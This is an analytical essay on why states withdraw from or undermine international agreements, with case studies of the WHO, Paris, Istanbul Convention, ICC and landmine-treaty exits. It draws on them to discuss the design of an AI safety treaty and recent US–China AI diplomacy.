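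Researchers also disagree about how to measure nationalism. Choi (2022) found that nationalism was an important driver of withdrawals after all. In a published letter, *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference* (2021), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas discussed whether to study states or individual leaders. Studying leaders makes sense if one president can take a country out of an agreement that the previous president supported. But it risks circular reasoning, because researchers who classify leaders as nationalist partly for quitting organisations are bound to find a link between nationalism and withdrawal.

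Another challenge concerns sovereignty more than populism. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) used an earlier version of the same withdrawal data, with 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, to examine two ways states hand authority to an organisation. States pool authority when they give up their veto and accept majority decisions, and they delegate it when they let an independent secretariat or court carry out tasks. Both made withdrawal more likely, especially by democracies, where voters can punish a government for a policy it could not block. Britain, for example, left UNESCO in 1985 after most members had rejected its proposals for reform.

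Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, however, say they tested for a link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals in several ways and found none. Since the two teams used much the same record of withdrawals, the disagreement probably comes from how they measured authority. The disagreement matters for the design of an AI treaty. MIRI's proposal to let a technical body change thresholds without going back to national legislatures would clearly delegate authority. This would help the treaty keep up with the technology, but if Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild are right, it would also make democracies more likely to leave.

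The data also end in 2022. In January 2026 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of these, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, meet the researchers' definition of a formal organisation. The United States kept its seats at the UN and the World Bank, where it has a great deal of power, and some of the 66 departures may never take effect. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that future exits may differ from past ones.

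The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism* treats Trump as an exception. Most right-wing populists in power attack elites but avoid outright exits, which would make them look incompetent or irresponsible, whereas Trump has acted on the rhetoric. This is compatible with populism having a weak average effect worldwide. But a weak average effect is little reassurance for an AI safety agreement, because Trump governs the country with the leading AI companies.

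### Agreements outside the data

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's dataset would not include the refusals of the migration compact or Brazil's departure from it in 2019, because the compact is not an organisation. Many arms control treaties are also missing because they have no secretariat. An AI safety agreement is most likely to be either a similar compact or a treaty without a secretariat. A treaty that set up its own inspectorate would more closely resemble the organisations in the data.

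*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) partly fills this gap by studying treaties instead of organisations. Its dataset contains 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left unilaterally, while other parties remained bound, only 572 times. In 222 of those cases, the state was the first to leave the treaty.

The dataset has 244 security treaties, but they account for only nine of the 222 first exits. Nine cases are too few to establish what makes states leave. Schmidt also excludes treaties between two countries, such as many of the best-known nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The registry does not show when a state stops complying without formally withdrawing. Schmidt mainly examines what happens after an exit, so the study does not settle whether populists leave treaties more often.

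Populism may affect whether states join more than whether they leave, and a count of withdrawals can't detect that. In *Strangers at the Gate*, Joller (2026) compares how quickly countries join organisations under different kinds of leader, and finds that they join more slowly under populists. Joller calls the estimate strictly provisional. The underlying theory is that populist leaders should be especially reluctant to join organisations with binding rules, and more open to informal ones.

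Vignoli studied 350 multilateral treaties and found that states with left-wing leaders were broadly more committed to them than states with centrist or right-wing leaders. This supports Joller only indirectly, because ideology is not the same as populism. Both results fit the wave of states refusing the migration compact. But the compact was an informal agreement, the kind Joller expects populists to tolerate.

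### How to weaken an agreement without leaving it

Leaving is only one way to undermine an agreement. *Beyond Exit* (Pacciardi, Spandler and Söderbaum, 2024) compared Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary with the first Trump administration and distinguished four forms of disengagement: criticism, obstruction, extortion and exit. Both governments often used the first three but rarely left. They switched tactics as circumstances changed, because populists in office have to satisfy supporters who want radical action while also dealing with practical needs.

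The American examples in this table come from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, and the last column gives possible equivalents for an AI safety agreement.

| Form | American example | Possible equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticism | Trump repeatedly called NATO obsolete and unfair | A president tells voters that the compute limit serves foreign elites |
| Obstruction | The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body | A member withholds its dues or vetoes every new threshold |
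| Extortion | Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union and won lower costs | A member threatens to leave unless its own companies get a higher limit |
| Exit | The United States left UNESCO in 2018 | A member gives notice and then resumes unrestricted training |

A government hostile to a compute limit could make it ineffective without leaving the treaty. If all members had to agree before the threshold could change, that government could veto each reduction needed to account for better algorithms, until the limit no longer prevented anything important. It would never have to give notice or defend a withdrawal in its legislature, and its partners would still be paying for inspections.

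A member can also weaken an agreement by withholding information. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) found that populist leaders are significantly less likely than other leaders to give international organisations scientific information, and that the information they do provide is less accurate. The researchers attribute this to populists' hostility to elites and their defence of state sovereignty. They studied fields such as public health and the environment, so the findings may not carry over fully to AI. But a compute limit would depend on reports about chips, data centres and training runs, and a government could send late or misleading reports for years while remaining a member.

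An obstructive partner may be worse for the other members than an absent one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization may have helped the remaining states agree on a pandemic treaty. A compute limit would be different because the other members would need a leading AI power to take part, so they might tolerate a good deal of obstruction before they were willing to let it leave.

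A government may keep cooperating despite its public hostility. JOP Blog's *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* reports that populist leaders who attack international organisations in public also engage with them in private. Voeten, in *Populism and Backlashes against International Courts*, found that many backlashes begin with rulings that fit a populist's story about domestic enemies, but that leaders do not always carry out their threats to leave. *Mandate Inflation* (2026) compares Trump, Brexit and Orbán and finds that politicians in all three cases presented outside constraints as obstacles to the will of the people. But Britain left the European Union, while Orbán fought it from inside.

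Similar rhetoric can still end in exit. Tuna applies the fourfold framework to Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, which left the Commonwealth in 2003 after Mugabe had portrayed the organisation as a neo-colonial threat to the country's sovereignty. Populist exits therefore also occur outside the Western right.

### Does one exit lead to another?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most withdrawals from organisations are one-offs. The migration dispute looked like contagion, in which one state's exit makes others more likely, because governments announced refusals within weeks of one another. When withdrawals do cluster, it is often because one country is leaving several bodies. Canada, for instance, left organisations for tourism, timber and international exhibitions after passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Other clusters came with geopolitical upheaval, as when the Axis powers left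 the League of Nations in the 1930s and the Soviet bloc left several global organisations around 1950.

The researchers make an exception for departures by powerful states. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left over the next five years, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. But they may have shared Britain's complaints without being influenced by its exit. Similarly, several countries left the International Whaling Commission around the same time because they disliked the same decisions.

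Schmidt, citing earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, accepts that one exit makes others more likely, and so focuses on the first state to leave each treaty. Most exits can still be isolated events. If withdrawal is very rare to begin with, one state's exit can double the risk that others will follow, and nearly all of them will still remain.

Brexit is the best-known test. Walter recounts that the 2016 referendum result delighted Eurosceptics elsewhere, and that Marine Le Pen in France and a far-right party in Slovakia were among those who called for votes of their own. Yet public support for the EU rose afterwards. Likewise, when Walter wrote in January 2019, no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

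Walter argues that the remaining members face an "accommodation dilemma". If they give the leaver generous terms, they preserve much of the cooperation but show other countries that leaving is worthwhile. If they impose harsh terms, they discourage imitators but also harm themselves. The rise in support after the British vote is consistent with deterrence, though it came before Britain had left and may have had other causes. Walter lists six national referendums between 2014 and 2016 that sought to reverse or limit existing international commitments, so attempts to escape such commitments clustered, although departures from the EU did not.

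The consequences of leaving an agreement deter other governments only if those governments can see them. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that leavers tend to receive worse ratings for political risk and are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Schmidt found that in the seven years after an exit, a treaty's remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the leaver than comparable outsiders did. The material damage seems smaller. A chapter on economic organisations in *Exit from International Organizations* found that the consequences for leavers were limited on average.

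Refusing a nonbinding text loses a government much less diplomatic goodwill than withdrawing from an agreement, which may explain why refusals cluster and withdrawals do not. Suppose that five governments would gain 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of support at home by refusing a text. Each would lose 4.5 units of diplomatic goodwill, minus 1 for each government that has already refused. The first government refuses because it gains more than it loses. The loss then falls to 3.5, so the second refuses too, and eventually all five do. If the loss instead starts at 10, as it might for withdrawal, no government leaves. Even if one leaves for reasons of its own, the loss for the others falls only to 9, which is still more than any of them would gain.

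The numbers are invented, but the migration compact shared several features with the case where refusing is easy. Austria's refusal gave other governments political cover, and the Marrakesh conference required them all to take a position at about the same time. A state leaving an organisation usually has to wait six months to a year, during which the others can see how the departure goes. Activists and politicians who oppose an agreement can also help a refusal spread. Chivvis and Vaishnav's *How Populist Middle Powers Are—and Are Not—Reshaping Global Politics* describes right-wing populist movements that copy one another's language and cooperate across borders.

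A nonbinding AI safety agreement would therefore be vulnerable to the same sort of wave. The risk would be greatest in the weeks before a signing summit, when one respected government's refusal could make it easier for several others to refuse. Letting governments raise objections privately well before then might help, since each could seek changes before refusing became politically rewarding.

The more serious consequences of leaving a binding compute limit should discourage states from casually copying one that leaves. But Brexit is a poor guide to what would happen if a leading AI power left. Britain's exit did not make EU membership dangerous for France, but if the United States or China left and resumed training, the remaining members could have a security reason to follow, even if their own voters had never objected to the agreement.

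## Why were some treaty withdrawals completed and others stopped?

The United States has twice given notice that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), both times under Donald Trump, but it left only once. Comparing the two cases is useful because the agreement and its exit rules stayed much the same while other things changed. Counts of how often states leave agreements provide little information about the months between an announcement and a departure, when opponents still have a chance to stop the withdrawal.

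### The United States, the WHO and the Paris Agreement

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues for the current financial year. Trump, who blamed the WHO for mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic and for being too close to China, used that right without asking Congress. He gave notice on 6 July 2020, so the withdrawal was due to take effect a year later. Joe Biden won the election that November and cancelled the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, more than five months before the withdrawal was due.

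Trump tried again on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His executive order said it revoked Biden's letter of cancellation. If that had revived the 2020 notice, the United States could have claimed to be out at once, because the one-year notice period had long since ended. But the UN counted a new year from 22 January 2025, when it received a new notice. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, more than nine months before the next congressional elections. The United States left owing roughly $260 million, so the condition about dues did not prevent the withdrawal either.

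The same order had immediately stopped American payments and recalled American staff, so for most of that last year the United States was still legally a member but largely did not take part. A notice period keeps a state's legal obligations in force, but it cannot make a hostile government cooperate. A country leaving an agreement that limits compute might likewise start preparing a forbidden training run on the day it gave notice.

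A state cannot give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change until the agreement has been in force for that state for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but he could not give notice until 4 November 2019. He did so that day, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the presidential election and 77 days before Biden could take office.

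Biden applied to rejoin the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2021, and the United States became a party again on 19 February, after an absence of 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The three-year wait before a party can give notice had already ended, so only the one-year notice period applied. The UN received the notice on 27 January 2025, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

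The same voters, on the same day in 2020, saved the country's membership of the WHO but not its membership of the Paris Agreement. The only thing that separated the two cases was whether the notice was still running when the new president took office. An election inside the notice period is not enough, because the winner also has to be in power before the period ends. (How long a notice period has to be to make that likely is a question about exit clauses.)

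The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement did little harm because rejoining was easy. Barack Obama had joined in 2016 without a Senate vote, so Biden did not need one either. If Biden had needed 67 senators, the United States would probably have stayed out. An absence of 107 days also matters very little for the climate, which responds to decades of emissions. It would matter more for a compute limit, because a state building at the fastest pace so far could nearly finish a frontier data centre in that time.

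### Turkey, Latvia and the Istanbul Convention

The Istanbul Convention is a Council of Europe treaty on combating violence against women and domestic violence. Conservative opponents in several countries object mainly to its use of the word "gender", which they see as a way to change the law on family and sexuality. A party can leave at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends.

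Turkey was the first country to ratify the convention, in 2012, after its parliament had approved it with no votes against. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ended Turkey's membership by decree. The official gazette published the decision on 20 March 2021, Turkey notified the Council of Europe two days later, and the withdrawal took effect on 1 July. Erdoğan's office said that people trying to "normalise" homosexuality had hijacked the convention. Thousands of people demonstrated in Istanbul and other cities, and opponents argued in court that a president could not undo what parliament had approved, but neither the protests nor the court challenges changed the outcome. No national election was due until 2023.

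Latvia ratified the convention only in 2023, seven and a half years after signing it. In late October 2025, its parliament, the Saeima, passed a bill to withdraw, with 56 of 100 deputies in favour. *Latvia's governing coalition is falling apart* (2025), published by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the populist opposition party Latvia First introduced the bill, and that it passed because the Union of Greens and Farmers, a governing party, voted with the opposition. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa's own party, New Unity, voted against it.

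President Edgars Rinkēvičs sent the withdrawal law back and asked deputies to leave the decision to the next parliament. More than 60,000 people signed a petition urging him to block it. On 5 November the Saeima agreed to postpone the matter until after the October 2026 election. Rinkēvičs could delay the withdrawal but not prevent it, because a Latvian president can return a law only once and the Saeima could have passed it again with a simple majority, which the law's supporters already had.

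The largest protest came a day after the deferral. Litvina (2026), in *Ko nākamā Saeima darīs ar Stambulas konvenciju?*, puts the crowd in Riga's cathedral square on 6 November at about 10,000, which made it the biggest demonstration in Latvia for many years. It cannot have caused the deferral, which was more likely due to the petition, the president's appeal and the concern expressed by diplomats from several large European countries. But the protest may have made politicians more reluctant to reopen the question.

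The dispute damaged the government anyway. OSW (2026) traces the collapse of Siliņa's cabinet in May 2026 to the quarrel over the convention. Andris Kulbergs, of the conservative United List, then formed a four-party coalition. Latkovskis recalls in the newspaper column *Iezīmējas Stambulas 2.0 kontūras* that the partners immediately agreed to leave ideologically sensitive questions alone, above all the convention.

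The election produced a parliament that looks less friendly to the convention than the old one. Three parties that OSW lists as supporting the withdrawal bill in 2025 (United List, Latvia First and the National Alliance) now have 68 of the 100 seats, according to Daily Baltic's *United List wins Latvia's election as coalition talks begin* (2026). The two that opposed it, New Unity and the Progressives, have 17. The politicians who wanted to leave have not lost power, so Latvia's membership has survived for now because they have lost interest in leaving.

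United List's leaders have called for patience. LA.LV's *AS norauj rokasbremzi Stambulas konvencijas jautājumā* reports that Edgars Tavars, a minister, said in October that it would be wiser to pause because leaving in a hurry could have bad consequences. Kulbergs suggested a consultative referendum, but the constitutional lawyer Edgars Pastars pointed out that this would require changing the constitution first. Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026) reports that Pastars also said the new parliament could leave the bill off its agenda.

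The National Alliance supports the convention's measures against violence but says it cannot accept the definition of "gender" (Daily Baltic, *Latvia’s next parliament to revisit Istanbul Convention dispute*, 2026). On 17 November 2026 it joined United List in a new government with 51 seats. The priorities listed in Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs coalition plans ministry reforms and a development fund* (2026) include defence, spending, growth and family values, but not the convention. The opposition has a majority on the foreign affairs and legal affairs committees (Daily Baltic, *Latvian opposition gains leverage in eight parliamentary committees*, 2026), but this gives the convention little protection because the largest opposition party is Latvia First. In early December 2026 Latvia was still a party to the convention, but a majority to leave could form again if United List changed its mind.

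Turkey and Latvia had the same exit clause, and there were large protests against withdrawal in both countries. Erdoğan could withdraw without anyone else's agreement. Latvia's president could formally delay the deputies' decision if he disagreed with it, which gave petitioners something to ask for. That extra step seems likely to have been decisive. But Erdoğan also had much firmer control of his country's politics than any Latvian politician has, and he might have got the withdrawal through parliament if he had needed its approval.

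### Hungary and the International Criminal Court

Hungary's government announced on 3 April 2025 that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, arrived in Budapest the same day. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had invited him despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes in favor of Hungary leaving International Criminal Court* (2025) quotes ministers as saying that the court had become "a political body". Parliament approved the withdrawal on 20 May by 134 votes to 37, with 7 abstentions.

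Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025 that it was withdrawing from the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. That date comes from *Hungary* (2025), the formal notice issued by the UN, which is the treaty's depositary and keeps the official record of its members. Article 127 of the statute requires one year's notice, so Hungary was due to leave on 2 June 2026.

Hungary was already failing to comply before it gave notice. ICC judges found on 24 July 2025 that it had broken its obligations by not arresting Netanyahu during his visit in April. They also confirmed that it remained bound until the withdrawal took effect, according to a press release from the ICC Assembly of States Parties (2025). The ruling had no practical effect on Orbán's government. According to bne IntelliNews, Hungary had never fully carried out the treaty, because parliament confirmed it in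 2001 but the state did not promulgate it as Hungarian law.

Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán's in a landslide on 12 April 2026. Magyar announced the next day that Hungary would stay in the International Criminal Court, but his government had only a few weeks to act once it took office. On 25 May it submitted a bill to repeal the withdrawal law, and parliament passed it two days later by 133 votes to 37, with five abstentions. János Bóka, a former minister from Orbán's party, complained that the deadlines left no time for a substantive debate (De Ruiter and K.Racz, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers vote to reverse exit from ICC initiated by Orbán*).

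President Tamás Sulyok, whom Justice Info's *Hungary lawmakers vote to stop Orban-initiated ICC exit* describes as an ally of Orbán, still had to sign the bill, and he did. The UN's second notice, *Hungary* (2026), records that Hungary withdrew its notification on 29 May, four days before the deadline. Hungary also cancelled its departure from a separate agreement that protects the court's staff the same day.

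If Sulyok had sent the bill back to parliament, as a Hungarian president may, the deadline for stopping the withdrawal might have passed before the bill became law. Magyar's government could perhaps have written to the UN without the law, since the campaign group NPWJ argued at the time that international law required only a formal communication to the UN secretary-general. But doing so while Hungarian law still required withdrawal would have invited a legal challenge. A president's power to delay a law, which helped keep Latvia in a different treaty, could therefore have contributed to Hungary's exit. Veto points protect the default outcome, which is withdrawal once a state has given notice.

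Hungary's parliament was hardly an obstacle in either direction, because each government had a large majority. It voted to leave with 134 votes under Orbán and to stay with 133 under Magyar. The 2025 vote may still have mattered because it took time. If Orbán had been able to give notice on the day of the announcement, as an American president can, Hungary would have left on 3 April 2026, nine days before the election. Notice came two months later, which moved the withdrawal date past the election and left Magyar's government enough time to stop it. Orbán's government could have moved faster, since Magyar's needed only five days from submitting its bill to notifying the UN.

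The Philippines and The Gambia both gave notice to leave the International Criminal Court under the same exit clause, but only the Philippines left. President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice on 17 March 2018, a month after the court's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of killings in his "war on drugs". The legislature did not vote on the withdrawal, and no national election was held before it took effect on 17 March 2019. The Gambia gave notice in November 2016. Its president lost an election three weeks later, and the new government cancelled the withdrawal in February 2017.

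Hungary's change of course did not start a trend. Parliamentarians for Global Action celebrates the result in *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court*, but also warns that withdrawals from the court are accelerating in 2026, including that of Naoero (Nauru).

### The landmine ban

Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They left for military reasons. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the five governments wanted the option of mining their own borders if Russia attacked.

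Each withdrawal passed parliament by a wide margin. Estonia's parliament voted to leave by 81 to 1, Finland's by 157 to 18 and Poland's lower house by 413 to 15. The Baltic states gave notice together on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. During the six-month notice period, Lithuania changed its prime minister but not its main governing party, and its withdrawal went ahead.

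Latvia provides an unusually clean comparison. In April 2025, the Saeima voted 66 to 14 to leave the landmine treaty, and six months later the same deputies voted to leave the Istanbul Convention. President Rinkēvičs signed the first law and sent back the second, although he had the same constitutional powers over both. A crowd of 10,000 protested against leaving the Istanbul Convention, but no comparable crowd came out for the landmine treaty. The president's power to send back a law therefore explains how people could stop a withdrawal but not why they wanted to, and a veto point helps an agreement only if whoever controls it has a reason to object.

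In these countries, mainstream parties that generally support international law decided that the treaty had become too dangerous. The withdrawals did not depend on the countries' populist parties, and an election would have made no difference because the mainstream parties' main rivals agreed. Members could leave an AI safety agreement in the same way, with the support of nearly every party, if Finke's scenario of an outsider overtaking them seemed likely. Notice periods that happen to include an election and laws that require a parliamentary vote would do little to prevent such withdrawals.

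The landmine treaty has one provision aimed at this danger. If a state is involved in an armed conflict when its notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. This prevented Ukraine from leaving, so in 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they could not make Ukraine comply. The five states that left did so while still at peace. A ban on leaving during an emergency may therefore encourage nervous members to leave before one begins.

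### The cases side by side

The table covers national elections only, and "stopped" means that the state was still a member when the notice would have run out.

| Case | Who could decide | Notice period | Election during the notice period? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, WHO, 2020 | President alone | One year | Yes, and the winner took office in time | Stopped on 20 January 2021 |
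| United States, WHO, 2025 | President alone | One year | No | Completed on 22 January 2026 |
| United States, Paris, 2019 | President alone | One year, after a three-year wait | Yes, but the winner took office 77 days too late | Completed on 4 November 2020; rejoined on 19 February 2021 |
| United States, Paris, 2025 | President alone | One year | No | Completed on 27 January 2026 |
| Turkey, Istanbul Convention | President alone, in practice | About three months | No | Completed on 1 July 2021 |
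| Latvia, Istanbul Convention | Parliament, but the president could send the law back once | About three months | Latvia never gave notice | On hold since 5 November 2025 |
| Hungary, ICC | Parliament, with the president's signature | One year | Yes, and the winner took office in time | Stopped on 29 May 2026 |
| Philippines, ICC | President alone, in practice | One year | No | Completed on 17 March 2019 |
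| The Gambia, ICC | President alone, in practice | One year | Yes, and the winner took office in time | Stopped on 10 February 2017 |
| Five neighbours of Russia, landmines | Parliaments, with the president's approval | Six months | No | Completed between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026 |

Excluding Latvia's dispute over the Istanbul Convention, these states gave notice of withdrawal 13 times. The three withdrawals that were stopped were the only ones in which an opponent of the withdrawal took office before the notice expired. The other ten were completed.

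### How far to trust the pattern

The pattern fits all 13 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the cases are not independent. The five landmine withdrawals were effectively one decision that neighbouring countries took together. The four American cases all involve Trump, with the 2020 election accounting for two and the start of his second term for the other two. The 13 cases therefore represent perhaps seven separate events. These events are also well known, and the reversals are well known partly because an election made them dramatic.

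Some withdrawals outside the table were stopped without a change of president. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the ICC and cancelled it in March 2017, after a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. In 2019, Trump reversed his decision to leave the Universal Postal Union. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that most threats to withdraw are not carried out, which suggests that most reversals happen quietly, before anyone gives formal notice. Cases chosen for their formal notices therefore make elections look more important than they are in general.

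Leaders also choose when to give notice. Trump ordered both of his second-term withdrawals on his first day back in office, when no election could interrupt them, and may well have learned from 2020. The absence of an election during the notice period is therefore partly a sign that the leader was determined to leave and planned for it. Drafters who adopt a one-year notice period because it worked against Orbán would be relying on the next government to repeat his mistake in timing.

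These cases show that elections can stop a withdrawal that is already under way. The new governments in Washington, Budapest and Banjul did so for no visible reason except that they disagreed with their predecessors. But elections can have this effect only where the parties disagree about the agreement. Biden and Magyar had both promised to reverse their countries' withdrawals, whereas no large party in Poland or Estonia offered to keep the landmine ban. An AI safety agreement that every major party had supported from the start would be less likely to face a notice of withdrawal, but if all those parties turned against it, there would be no major party left to reverse the withdrawal.

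A withdrawal that has been stopped can be revived. The United States left the WHO five years after Biden cancelled its first attempt, and Latvia's bill could return at any time. Orbán's party voted against staying in the ICC even after losing the election, and a future government that shared its view would need only a parliamentary majority and a year's notice to leave.

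## How has opposition to global rules affected AI cooperation so far?

No binding treaty limits frontier AI, so no government has withdrawn from one. States have made declarations, set up technical institutes and signed one broad convention on AI and human rights. Most of this happened between late 2023 and late 2024, while Joe Biden was US president. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a very different view of AI risk, and the period since then is an early test of how such commitments hold up under a government that dislikes them.

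### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain's Conservative government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. The declaration promised joint research and further summits but set no limits, so it gave Trump little to repudiate.

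The break came at the Paris summit in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to endorse a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries, including China, endorsed. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The Paris statement put less weight on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration had, so dislike of safety limits can't fully explain the American refusal. The new administration probably disliked the language on inclusion, sustainability and global governance at least as much.

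Britain had also changed government, but its new Labour leaders were not populists and did not object on sovereignty grounds. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was really following Washington, and the timing makes that hard to rule out.

The United States did endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, but that declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Endorsing such a declaration is therefore weak evidence that the US government would accept any outside constraint.

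### The safety institutes change their names

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024 they and eight other members launched an international network of these institutes. Both institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It kept testing frontier models for dangers such as helping people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. It still runs voluntary tests with companies, but its new remit includes assessing rival countries' models and resisting foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome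 to American firms. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The technical work seems to have survived because the government still wanted it for national security, its main concern. Knowing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is useful even to an administration that rejects AI regulation. But the American institute now has a duty that works against international rules, and changing its remit attracts much less attention than closing it would have.

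### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires its parties to ensure that AI systems are used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security activities and sets no compute limit. The United States, an observer in the negotiations, pressed for lighter treatment of companies. The final text lets each party decide how to address risks from private developers.

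The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The United States has not ratified it, and the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, is very unlikely to try. Trump could cancel the signature's limited legal effect with a letter, as George W. Bush's administration did with the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2002. He has little reason to do so, because signing without ratifying places almost no obligations on the United States.

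Negotiators had weakened the convention partly to keep the United States involved, and the weaker wording now applies to everyone else who joins. Concessions to a wavering government achieve little if it can sign and then never ratify. The convention partly guards against this problem because it takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, but none of the five has to come from a leading AI power.

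### What the United States rejected in 2026

Trump's January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies had little direct effect on AI cooperation. None of those bodies existed mainly to govern AI. The order also did not cover the OECD, which maintains the 2019 AI principles, or the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although it can write reports but cannot regulate anyone. The vote suggests that American opposition did not spread to many other countries, though about 70 did not vote.

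In June the administration offered other governments an alternative, a "Declaration on AI Opportunity". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented it at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg said governments should approach AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said more than 20 countries supported the initiative, and dismissed AI governance through the UN or China's new AI organisation as a "myth".

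The administration also reportedly planned to make other governments choose between its AI coalition and China's. This would be a problem for any agreement on frontier AI, which needs both countries, because each government that picked a side would have a diplomatic stake in keeping the coalitions separate.

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Earlier that day, António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in resisting ground rules.

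### What the United States agreed with China

American officials were discussing AI risks with China in the same week. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump, meanwhile, posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees this as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy don't fully match.

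Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with the United States and China agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

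China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but their officials had met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed before Biden left office, so Trump had no working dialogue to end. His administration started a new one 20 months into his term.

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

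Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent did not expect competition between the countries to affect this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account recorded calls for cooperation from both leaders but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

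The military agreement resembles one that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's version, as Bessent describes it, covers more kinds of military action. Trump seems to have kept the substance of Biden's nonbinding commitment, and perhaps extended it, even though he opposed much of Biden's AI policy.

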